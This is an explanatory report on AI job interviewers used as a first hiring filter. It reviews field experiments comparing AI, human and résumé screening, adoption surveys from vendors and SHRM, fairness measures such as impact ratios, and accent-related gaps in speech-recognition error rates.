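# AI interviewers as a first filter for job applicants: fairness, bias and consent

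## What is an AI job interview, and where does it sit in hiring?

An AI job interview is a job interview in which software asks the questions, rates the answers, or both. Applicants take it by phone, in a chat window or on video, usually near the start of hiring and often before anyone at the company has spoken to them. Strictly speaking, an *AI interviewer* is software that asks questions and reacts to the answers. In a *one-way interview* (also called asynchronous), the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Either format can produce an *interview score*, which is any rating, rank or report the software generates from the answers. *Vendors* are the companies that build these tools and sell them to employers.

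Employers buy AI interviewers mostly to handle the volume of applications. Applicants now use language models (models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language) to write applications, and recruiting teams have not grown to keep up. SHRM, a US membership body for human resources staff, reported in its July 2026 overview, *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, that adoption is strongest in frontline hiring, campus recruiting and early-career programmes. Students, recent graduates and frontline workers are therefore the applicants most likely to meet an AI interviewer.

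### One applicant's path

PSG Global Solutions is a recruitment firm that hires for large American and European companies, including for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment at the firm and describe its hiring process in detail in *Voice AI in Firms*.

The applicant fills in a short online form. Before any interview, an algorithm turns the form into an "engagement score", which rises with the amount of detail she gives, and the firm drops online applicants who score below a threshold. If she passes, she receives interview invitations by phone, text and email. A recruiter or an AI voice agent then interviews her for 10 to 20 minutes. Both follow the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as where she lives, which shifts she can work, her career goals and her experience. Next she takes a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter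 reviews the transcript, recording and test results, rates the interview on a three-point scale, and decides whether she is good enough for an offer. Background checks and training follow.

Software at this firm screens the forms, conducts the interviews and transcribes them, but it does not score the interviews or reject anyone afterwards. Other employers also let software score the answers, rank the applicants by score, and reject the ones at the bottom.

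Many applicants never reach an interview of any kind. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering. Greenhouse, a vendor of hiring software, puts the share that reaches an interview at three in 100, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). So an AI interview may well come after a résumé screener, a different tool with its own errors, and a rejected applicant may not know which tool screened her out, or even that she was rejected. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 28% of the US job seekers who had completed such an interview moved to the next round, 13% got a formal rejection, and 51% never heard back.

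### How a voice agent works

A voice agent runs three programs in a loop. The first, *speech recognition*, converts the applicant's speech into text. It matches the waveform to phonetic units, the small sounds that make up words, and then infers which words they most likely form. A language model helps at this step, which matters when the line is noisy or the applicant mumbles.

The text then goes to a language model, which generates a reply based on the conversation so far. The reply may be the next question in the guide, or a follow-up if the applicant has mentioned, for example, a gap between jobs. A text-to-speech system then converts the reply to phonetic symbols, sets the stress, intonation and pace, and passes the result to a vocoder, which generates the audible voice. The process repeats when the applicant answers.

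All this has to happen fast, because the delays of the separate programs add up and a long silence on the phone unsettles people. The language model can also drift off topic or make fluent but false statements, so the firm needs guardrails. At PSG, the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI.

Speech recognition errors are harder to notice than a dropped call because the transcript still looks clean. A PSG recruiter can check the recording, but where software scores the transcript, a misheard word can affect the score without anyone checking it.

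### From transcript to score

The recruitment platform micro1 works that way. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes its system. Two of the paper's four authors list micro1 as an affiliation.

The platform generates a list of skills and an interview plan from the employer's job description. The AI interviewer then talks with the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, asking one opening question per skill and follow-ups to test how deep the applicant's knowledge goes. Interviews for technical jobs also include a short coding task. Afterwards, a language model uses the transcript and any code to rate each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter receives a report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, and an automated proctoring score. The report also links to the video and full transcript, but recruiters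 typically do not open the link.

micro1's prompts and its method for combining skill ratings into the 0 to 100 score are trade secrets, but the pass rule for one job, junior front-end engineer, is public. An applicant needed at least a Mid-level rating in each of three web development skills (React, JavaScript and CSS), at least Mid-level soft skills, a proctoring score of 70% or more, and two years of relevant experience. An applicant rated Senior in React and JavaScript would therefore fail if they were rated Junior in CSS or had only 18 months of experience, however high their overall score.

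For that job, the platform invited 25,536 applicants to the AI interview. About 6,400 completed it and 287 met the pass rule, while recruiters had 35 places on the shortlist.

Aka and colleagues checked the AI's ratings. An outside developer, who did not know the AI's scores, read 60 transcripts and judged whether each applicant had shown any ability in each of the three skills. The developer and the AI agreed in 96.1% of cases. This suggests that the AI can tell whether an applicant has any ability in a skill such as React. But the check did not test whether the AI can distinguish Junior from Mid-level ability, which the pass rule depends on.

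### Who asks, and who decides

People argue about "AI interviews" as if they were one thing, and a good deal of the confusion comes from mixing up three arrangements.

At PSG, software asks the interview questions and a human makes the decision. Evidence from PSG can therefore show whether a machine gets useful answers from applicants and whether they mind being interviewed by one. It can't show whether a machine would rate those answers fairly, because no machine rated them.

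In one-way interviews, applicants often answer recorded or written questions, and software scores their answers. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, comparing the AI's assessments with those of human recruiters. Findings about bias or accuracy in these interviews apply to the scoring, while findings about applicants' discomfort may have more to do with talking to a blank screen.

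Other software asks the questions, scores the answers and rejects applicants with no person involved. Critics usually have this arrangement in mind, and it has the least research behind it. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and recorded how much the software in each could do and who made the employment decision. None of the 40 established that software can safely make the final decision alone.

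The line between human and automatic rejection is blurry in practice. Formally, micro1's system is only advisory, since every applicant in the experiment went forward to a recruiter, whether they had passed, failed or never taken the interview. But a recruiter filling 35 places from 25,536 applicants is not going to review them all. Aka and colleagues report that recruiters did not consider people who had skipped the interview, and concentrated on those with a pass. For nearly everyone else, the software's verdict was final, even though a human formally held the decision.

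Employers' accounts of how much AI decides without human review vary widely. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing service, only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human looks at them. That figure covers applications in general, not interviews, and comes from another résumé company, whose *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human resources employees. The tenfold gap between two such similar groups probably reflects the wording of the questions more than a real difference in hiring practices.

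### From recorded video to conversation, and how far it has spread

The one-way video interview came first. On platforms such as HireVue, applicants answered set questions on camera, and many platforms added software that rated facial expressions and tone of voice, often on assumptions with no scientific support (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, 2026). Language models then made two-way interviews possible. The AI interviewer in *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of simulated interviews for customer support jobs, takes turns, clarifies its questions and adapts to the answers in real time. Lifelike video avatars have caught on less. The co-founder of one vendor, Tenzo AI, told SHRM that candidate satisfaction fell when the company tried avatars, and that the company recommends a plain phone call for nurses and truck drivers.

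Estimates of how many employers use AI interviewers run from about a tenth to a half, and most come from companies with something to sell:

- Resume.org, which offers a résumé builder, surveyed 1,399 US workers in August 2025. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports that 57% of companies used AI in hiring, 34% of those used it in interviews, and half of *those* let it conduct them. That multiplies out to just under 10%.
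- TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, found 21% of US organisations using generative AI for at least initial interviews, as reported by Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*.
- Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries for a report of November 2026. It found 52% of employers using AI interviews, and 73% when it added those who planned to within a year.

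Greenhouse also surveyed 1,200 US job seekers and found that 63% had been through an AI interview by May 2026, up 13 points in six months. Four days after publishing the survey, the company announced that it was buying Ezra AI Labs, which makes a voice AI interviewer, and it completed the purchase the same month (Greenhouse, 2026). Greenhouse therefore gains if employers believe that most other employers already use AI interviews, though this doesn't make its numbers wrong.

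The main figure from a body that does not sell interviewing software is much lower. SHRM surveyed human resources staff in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting for any purpose, including routine tasks like scheduling. (The report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Half of US job seekers could still have met an AI interviewer at around that time, because the share of applicants who meet these tools can be much higher than the share of employers who use them. In SHRM's survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in human resources, against 33% of small ones, and a single big employer can interview tens of thousands of people. Job seekers also apply to many employers, and one AI interview is enough for them to be counted.

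### The case for and against

Supporters argue that software can interview applicants whom recruiters would not have had time to call. They add that it treats people more evenly. In the revised *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found that AI-led interviews were more structured and consistent than human ones, while still responsive to the individual. An interview can also test skills that a résumé only lists.

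Critics answer that the value of consistency depends on how well the interview is designed. Johnny Campbell, who runs a training company for recruiters, says, "AI doesn't fix broken interviewing. It scales it." Critics also object that applicants cannot see or contest how software scores them. Hiring managers may treat a polished summary as a decision, a case of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The interviews also take up applicants' time. At 30 minutes each, the people who completed micro1's interview for that one junior job spent a total of about 3,200 hours competing for 35 places on a shortlist.

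### Measuring a filter

Arguments about fairness in hiring rely on a few simple quantities. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. If 100 women and 100 men take an AI interview, and 30 of the women and 50 of the men pass, the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so for the women it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. *Adverse impact* means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, and US guidance treats a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of it (the "four-fifths rule"). In this example, 40 women would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

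The impact ratio depends on which stages of hiring it covers. If a résumé screener and an AI interview each have a ratio of 0.85, both meet the threshold, but their combined ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which falls below it. The ratio also depends on which applicants are counted. At micro1, 4.5% of people who completed the interview passed, compared with 1.1% of people who were invited. If one group drops out more than another, only a ratio based on everyone invited will reflect that.

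*Predictive validity*, which is separate from the impact ratio, is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as job performance or retention. A coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1 but no predictive validity, while a test that forecasts well can still have an impact ratio below 0.8. The choice of outcome matters as much as the strength of the forecast. Aka and colleagues had no data on how well the people hired did their work, so they used a human manager's subjective pass or fail decision in a final interview.

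## Do AI interviews select better than human interviewers or résumés?

The case for AI interviews depends largely on the weaknesses of résumés and human interviews. Résumés have become harder to tell apart since applicants began writing them with language models, and people with short work histories have little to put on one. A conversation reveals more, but two recruiters may ask different questions and grade the same answer differently. If AI interviews work as advertised, employers get better hires, and some applicants who would have been rejected on their résumés get to show what they can do.

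Three field experiments (randomised trials with real applicants for real jobs) report similar-sounding headline results, but they made different comparisons, so a result favouring AI in one doesn't carry over to the others. Jabarian and Henkel compared an AI interviewer with a human one. Aka and colleagues compared an AI interview with a résumé alone. Avery and colleagues studied one-way interviews and had both software and professional recruiters score the same recordings.

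### An AI interviewer against a human recruiter

The largest of the three took place at PSG, the recruitment firm in the Philippines where software asks the questions and humans decide. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. It found 67,056 eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to the AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The other eligible applicants could choose, and most chose the AI. Applicants who got the voice agent learned at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

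| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still in the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. In relative terms, offers rose by 12% and job starts by 18%. One-month retention rose by 17% in the 2025 version and 18% in the 2026 revision, according to Zhao and Wei. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work, and eight more still there after a month. The comparison counts everyone assigned to the AI, including people who refused to talk to it (5% of interviews) and people whose interview the software mishandled (7%), so the gains already account for these cases. When Jabarian and Henkel surveyed PSG's recruiters, 61% predicted that AI interviews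 would be of lower quality, and only 15% predicted more offers.

Among people who started work, about 82% were still there a month later whether a human (626 of 763) or an AI (2,172 of 2,653) had interviewed them, so the AI did not select people who were more likely to stay once they had started. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer, and those who accepted one were more likely to start work (73% against 69%). That matters to a firm that loses many recruits before their first day. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% retention advantage among people who had started the job, but in the paper that 6% applies to people who had accepted an offer.

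Jabarian later reported in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (November 2026) that the retention advantage lasted up to four months. The 2026 revision also finds no decline in productivity among AI-interviewed hires. Zhao and Wei note that the firm had performance records for only some of the hires, and that the three productivity measures cover different sets of workers and months. The productivity result is reassuring, but the evidence for it is fairly limited.

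### Why did the AI interviews lead to more offers?

Jabarian and Henkel credit consistency. When dozens of recruiters each run interviews in their own way, differences between recruiters end up in the record looking like differences between applicants. A reviewer can't compare two people's willingness to work nights if the interviewer only asked one of them. The transcripts fit this account. The median AI interview covered nine of the 14 possible topics and the median human one covered five. Applicants also gave the AI more of what went with job offers in human-led interviews, such as a longer back-and-forth, and less of what went with rejection, such as murmurs of agreement and questions to the interviewer. (That last one cuts both ways, since an applicant who asks fewer questions also learns less about the job.)

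This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once.

Human recruiters often ended a call early when the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to commute. About a quarter of human-led interviews ended that way, against roughly 7% of AI-led ones. The gap in topics covered therefore partly reflects recruiters saving time for themselves and the applicants, rather than interviewing badly. The gap was small on the stricter measure of a "comprehensive" interview, which required at least eight topics, a natural opening and close, and an engaged applicant: 42% of AI-led interviews met it, against 39% of human-led ones.

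The two groups also differed in who reviewed the applicants. Recruiters who conducted interviews evaluated the same applicants afterward, while AI interviews were evaluated by a recruiter who had only the recording and transcript. A separate reviewer may be more lenient, or more careful, than someone who has just spent 15 minutes on the phone with the applicant. To test this, PSG would have needed a group in which one human interviewed and a different human reviewed.

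Speed may have contributed too. The AI could interview applicants as soon as they received the invitation, and in this industry people apply to several recruitment firms and take the first decent offer. But recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so they lost some of the time saved at the start.

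The finding that the firm filled more jobs with the AI still stands, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI itself and how much from a fixed script and a second reader, both of which people could provide. "AI is not so magic," Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review. He attributed the benefit to covering a set of topics in a fixed order and in consistent language.

Recruiters rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than those conducted by humans, 2.01 on average against 1.90 on the three-point scale, entirely because fewer applicants got the lowest mark. The share with the top mark barely changed. But recruiters seem to have treated the AI's interviews with some caution. When deciding on offers, they relied less on the interview rating and more on the English test than they did for applicants they had interviewed themselves. They also knew which interviews the AI had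 conducted, so their views about AI may have affected their ratings.

### How far the PSG result travels

PSG's clients need a constant supply of staff, so its recruiters judge whether each applicant meets a standard, and offering one person a job doesn't reduce another's chances. Most employers have a fixed number of vacancies. An employer with one vacancy still makes one hire after switching to AI interviews, so a higher offer rate at PSG doesn't show whether AI interviews would help that employer pick a better person. Jabarian himself cautions in Chicago Booth Review that current voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best.

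The experiment's most quoted fairness finding should also be read with caution. In a survey after the interview, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported feeling that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on very few people, 62 of 1,818 respondents in the AI group and 22 of 346 in the human group. (These counts, from the paper, give 3.4% and 6.4%, slightly above the percentages it reports.) Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. More importantly, the survey measured how applicants felt. A company could halve its complaints and still have an impact ratio of 0.6, because applicants can't know whom else the firm selected.

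On 1 August 2025, after the experiment ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as Chief AI Economist at PSG and a renewed five-year research partnership that gives access to future data. The paper discloses this. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits how much anyone could have shaped the results afterwards. Still, the main evidence that AI interviewers match human ones comes from a single firm, which the lead author now advises.

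### An AI interview against a résumé

Aka and colleagues asked what an AI interview adds when the recruiter would otherwise see only a résumé. They ran two experiments at micro1, where software conducts the interview and rates the answers.

The first experiment measured the value of giving recruiters the AI's interview report. The researchers advertised four technology jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview. They then randomly split the 1,108 who completed it between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score, but only one also saw the AI's interview report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the people on it without knowing which set of recruiters had picked them. Because everyone in the comparison had finished the AI interview, dropout can't explain the result.

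The hiring manager passed 46% of the people recruiters picked with the AI report and 29% of those they picked from résumés alone. The report probably helps, but the estimated gain of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 34.

The AI report helped recruiters choose among the strongest-looking applicants, whose automated résumé scores were bunched near the maximum. Recruiters with the report picked people with somewhat weaker résumé scores (about 5.5 points lower on average) but stronger demonstrated skills. In the second experiment, the AI rated 21% of people who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill listed on their résumé. An outside developer largely agreed with the AI's ratings but judged from transcripts, so an answer garbled by speech recognition would have led both to the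 same mistake.

The second experiment tested the whole process as an employer would use it. For one junior front-end job, the platform randomly assigned 25,536 applicants to a route with an AI interview and 8,957 to a résumé route without one. Recruiters on each route picked 35 people for the final interview. The hiring manager passed 19 from the AI route and 12 from the résumé route, a gain of 20 percentage points.

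This is weaker evidence than the first result, even though it sounds better. More than 34,000 people applied, but the comparison rests on only 70 of them and a difference of seven passes. With a standard error of 11.8 points, the plausible range runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 43. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels thousands of times, about 15% of the shuffles produced a gap at least this large. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics gives a larger and statistically firmer estimate (26.2 points, with about 3% of shuffles producing a gap that large), but with so few people it seems safer to give more weight to the raw comparison.

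It is also somewhat unclear what the second experiment measured. Recruiters on the AI route had almost three times as many applicants to choose from, which could improve a shortlist even if the interview were useless. The researchers simulated this effect in two ways and found an advantage of 4.5 points in one simulation and none in the other. The AI route also selected people who were willing to do the interview, so its finalists may have been keener as well as more skilled.

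The results look encouraging for people with unimpressive résumés. When Aka and colleagues re-ranked applicants by AI score instead of résumé score, the third who rose most had an average of 2.7 years of experience, against 5.6 for the third who fell most. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since someone at the top of the résumé ranking can only fall. Better evidence comes from 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles. The researchers tested how well a model could predict who would pass the final interview, measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed (0.5 is no better than guessing). Adding the AI's ratings raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the others. Résumés were a weak guide to junior applicants, and the interview supplied much of the missing information. But the sample includes only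 candidates whom recruiters had already advanced, so nobody knows how well the ratings would work on everyone who applied.

Two of the authors are affiliated with micro1, which sells the system. The random assignment and the blinded hiring manager help protect the results against bias, and the paper states plainly that its samples are small. It would help if someone without a stake in the product repeated the experiment with ten times as many finalists.

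### Who pays for the interview?

About 75% of the people micro1 invited in the second experiment did not complete the AI interview. Employers might not mind losing them, assuming that people who won't spend half an hour on an application don't want the job very much. Aka and colleagues found some support for that assumption. Five months later, 16% of the non-completers they checked on LinkedIn had reported a new job, compared with 21% of people who had completed the interview but failed it. Neither group had advanced with this employer, so the difference suggests that the completers were searching harder, though it could also mean that they had more free time. Applicants' recorded characteristics, including experience, education and gender, explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

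The interview moved work from the employer to the applicants. Aka and colleagues count about 40 minutes per interview, or some 4,170 hours across all applicants. They estimate that the better shortlist cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. At $55 an hour, the employer saves roughly $4,300, or about $1.03 for each hour applicants spent. If an applicant's hour is worth more than that, the applicants' time is worth more than the wages saved, and the process can be worthwhile overall only if it leads to much better matches between people and jobs.

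AI interviews don't necessarily take up more of applicants' time. At PSG, the voice agent replaced a recruiter's phone call of about the same length. At micro1, the interview replaced a few minutes of uploading a résumé. The complaint that AI interviews waste applicants' time is much stronger at micro1, and cases like it are likely to become common because software interviews cost employers so little.

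### Recorded answers drive people away

Avery and colleagues measured dropout more directly. In spring 2024 they advertised three US technology jobs (programmer, web designer and content creator) on behalf of an organisation and received 3,296 applications. Applicants learned by email that they had passed the first stage. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. Another 94 had to book a Zoom interview with a person. The remaining 2,535 had to record answers to five set questions, by audio or video.

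In the control group, 85% of people continued, compared with 68% for the live interview (a relative drop of 20%) and 40% for the one-way interview (a relative drop of 53%). The control group only had to click a link, which takes no effort, so some drop was inevitable, and the fairer comparison is between the two kinds of interview. The live group had only 94 people, so its 68% could easily be off by nine or ten points either way, but it would still be well above 40%.

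The recording seems to have put people off more than the AI did. The researchers told some applicants that AI would score their answers and others that the hiring team would, and completion differed by only 3 points, which could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. In a follow-up survey experiment, people who imagined being invited to a one-way interview thought that they faced more competition and that the process was less fair. The 53% is therefore not good evidence of how applicants react to a conversational AI interviewer, though people often confuse one-way interviews with conversational ones.

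The one-way interview also did not weed out weaker applicants, since the employer lost over half of its best applicants as well as over half of the rest. Among applicants with a college degree, 41% completed the interview, almost the same as the overall rate. The rate was 36% among the tenth with the most experience and 44% among the tenth with the highest résumé scores.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview, while men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue. The test of whether the format caused the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). At micro1, women also dropped out more often than men, by a small margin of about 1.5 points.

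### Software and recruiters scoring the same answers

Both software and human evaluators scored the one-way interviews of 1,019 applicants. The software came from a major interview platform and analysed only the transcripts. It combined RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that analyses text but does not hold conversations, with a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. Four experienced evaluators at a recruitment firm watched or listened to the recordings and scored them using the same criteria.

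The software rated women higher than the humans did, and men lower. It also rated applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, who in this study were mainly Black and Hispanic, higher than the humans did. When Avery and colleagues drew up shortlists of the top quarter, women made up 52% of the software's list and 37% of the human one. Minority applicants made up 37% of the software's list and 30% of the human one.

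The impact ratios don't show that the software was fairer. Women were 41% of the people who completed the interview, so their selection rate on the human shortlist was about 0.85 of the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. On the software's shortlist, the *men's* selection rate was only about 0.64 of the women's, which fails it. A rejected man could cite that ratio, just as a rejected woman could if the positions were reversed. Whether the software corrected a human bias or introduced a new one depends on whether the women were stronger candidates. They might have been, particularly as the format had already driven off more women than men, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined. Finding out would require knowing how the applicants did later, not just who was shortlisted.

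### Which scores predicted success?

Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year after they applied and found about 80%. Around 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were in the same model, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing. The AI was also better at predicting which unemployed applicants would find work. The researchers found no sign that its scores predicted less well for either gender or for minority applicants, which is some reassurance about the shortlists.

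AI scores predicted who got a new job better than recruiters' scores did, but both predicted it poorly. AI scores explained about 2% of the variation, and recruiters' scores explained about 0.6%. When both scores were in the same model, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level.

Another problem is that the outcome, getting a job somewhere, isn't the same as being good at that job. Hiring also reflects the biases of other employers, who may even have used the same software. The platform's customers included more than 60% of the Fortune 100, so an applicant who scored highly here might have found work elsewhere partly because the same tool scored them highly there. If this happened often, the tool's scores were to some extent predicting its own scores at other companies, but Avery and colleagues can't tell how often it did.

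### How inconsistent are human interviewers?

The same study provides some of the best evidence that human judgement is erratic. All four evaluators scored the same 100 applicants, and their ratings correlated at 0.66. Avery and colleagues call this high agreement, and it may be by the standards of the field. But the result for an applicant near the cut-off still depends a good deal on which evaluator scores them.

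The evaluators' scores for the first question also correlated at over 0.8 with their scores for each later question, compared with around 0.5 for the software. The evaluators seem to have formed an impression in the first couple of minutes and then mostly repeated it. The high correlations could also mean that good applicants answered every question well and the evaluators noticed. But adding the later questions made the software's scores steadily better at predicting who would get a new job, and did very little for the evaluators' scores.

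The human interviewers' scores also varied with the time of day, even though applicants came up in random order. Scores began low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off and rose again in the evening. Those given later in the day predicted new jobs less well. The interviewers avoided the ends of the scale, and nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, which makes it hard to tell a strong applicant from a decent one.

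At PSG, some recruiters made offers several times as often as others. This variation could reflect differences between sites and jobs as well as between recruiters, so it is weaker evidence than four people marking the same recordings.

A fixed scoring model has the real advantage of not getting tired, but its mistakes are consistent too. A recruiter who undervalues one type of answer when tired at the end of the day harms some applicants, whereas a model with the same fault scores that type of answer too low for every applicant at every employer that uses the tool, so the errors never average out.

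### When a score favours the people the format drives away

An employer can look fair at one stage and unfair overall, because dropout and scoring can have opposite effects. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an employer invites 1,000 women and 1,000 men to a one-way interview. The format deters more women than men, so 300 women and 500 men complete it. The software then passes 30% of those women and 24% of those men.

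- Among people who completed the interview, women have the higher selection rate. The men's impact ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule.
- Among everyone invited, 90 women and 120 men got through, so the selection rates are 9% and 12%. The women's impact ratio is 9 / 12 = 0.75, which fails it.

The vendor can truthfully report that its score favours women, even though the employer ends up with fewer women than if it had chosen at random.

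The dropout gap was much smaller than this in Avery and colleagues' experiment, where roughly 37% of women and 42% of men completed the interview. The software rated women more favorably, which more than offset their higher dropout rate. Human raters' scores gave women an impact ratio of 0.85 among people who completed the interview, but only about 0.75 among everyone invited. An employer that adopted one-way interviews but kept human raters, perhaps out of caution about AI, would have had the worse result for women.

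### What none of the experiments tested

None of the three experiments tested what happens when software rejects applicants unaided. People made the final decisions at PSG and micro1, and Avery and colleagues constructed their AI shortlists afterwards to compare them with the human ones.

It would be hard to measure whether AI interviews select better than human interviewers or résumés, because employers only see how the people they hire perform and don't find out when they have rejected someone who could have done the job. Researchers sometimes try to get around this with simulations. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) examines the sensible question of when an automated interview has too little evidence to support a decision. But its experiments used synthetic answers instead of real applicants, and models from a single family wrote the answers and supplied most of the reference judgements,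 so agreement between the two may only reflect the models' consistency with themselves.

No one yet knows how the people selected perform over the long run. The follow-up at PSG covers four months, with productivity records for some of the hires. Aka and colleagues tracked who passed a final interview and who reported a new job within five months. Avery and colleagues waited a year, but observed only whether people had jobs and how senior those jobs were. Four months is a reasonable period for call-centre work, where as many as 60% of US staff leave each year, but a software engineer may have barely settled in by then.

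An employer could run a better test if it were willing to hire some applicants who failed the software's screening. It would use the software to score everyone, hire a few people at random from below the cut-off along with those above it, and compare their work after a year or two.

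## Does the software hear and read every applicant equally well?

An applicant can lose marks in an AI interview for reasons unrelated to the merit of her answers. If the software scores a transcript, speech recognition errors can make a clear answer look muddled, or leave out a technical term and make her seem not to know it. Even when the transcript is accurate, the model may prefer one way of phrasing an answer to another. Newer models process the audio directly instead of a transcript, but they also pick up the applicant's accent and apparent gender.

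### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a speech recogniser's mistakes is the *word error rate*. To calculate it, compare the transcript with what the speaker actually said. Count the words the software replaced (substitutions, S), added (insertions, I) or left out (deletions, D), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) includes a recording of a speaker with an Indian accent reading "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys". Whisper-large-v3, a popular speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". It replaced four of the seven words (*you*, *grow*, *sea* and *monkeys*) and added two, so the word error rate is 6/7, or 86%. The transcript is still fluent English, so a recruiter skimming it would have no reason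 to suspect a mistake.

Word error rate counts all words equally. If software drops *not* from "I have not missed a deadline", it makes one error in six words (17%) and reverses the answer. If it instead adds a stray *the*, the rate may be about the same, but the mistake does no harm. A higher rate means more chances of a damaging mistake, but it doesn't show how many mistakes matter.

### How big are the gaps?

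Ginjala and colleagues tested nine general-purpose recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. In one set, US speakers from different ethnic groups all read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. All nine recognisers had their highest error rate on Black speakers. The table compares Whisper-large-v3 with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate of the nine on that set. Its last row comes from a separate crowd-sourced collection.

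| Word error rate | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| White US speakers | 9.42% | 2.79% |
| Black US speakers | 10.25% | 8.45% |
| Speakers with an Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% |

Qwen makes fewer errors than Whisper for every group here, but it makes three times as many for Black speakers as for white speakers. At these rates, in an interview where the applicant speaks 1,500 words, it would make about 127 errors for a Black applicant and 42 for a white one. Whisper's gap between Black and white speakers is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it gets nearly one word in five wrong for people with Indian accents.

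About half of the errors that the large version of Whisper made on Indian-accented speech were words that nobody had said. It turned one sentence about an unpopular officer into "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. The large version was more accurate overall than the small and medium versions, but it did worse on Indian accents than either the small (17.6%) or the medium (13.2%). An employer that upgraded to it because of its overall accuracy would have got less accurate transcripts of applicants with Indian accents.

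Pauses and background noise can also widen the gap between accents. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each clip's length, the small Whisper model's error rate on African accents rose more than fourfold, while its rate on Canadian accents barely changed. This is a realistic problem because people pause to think in interviews. With moderate background noise, Qwen's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate on Canadian accents did not rise.

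These gaps have not consistently narrowed as the technology has improved. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) with whichever accent had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Some of the latest recognisers still had a gap of about 10 points when people read aloud and 20 points when they spoke freely, as people do in interviews. These figures are for the worst-served accents, so the gap for a typical accented speaker will be smaller.

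The error rate for a minority accent also sometimes rose from one generation of recognisers to the next, by as much as 65 points. Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their products. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems took any account of accent diversity, so a new version can get much worse for Vietnamese speakers without its developer noticing.

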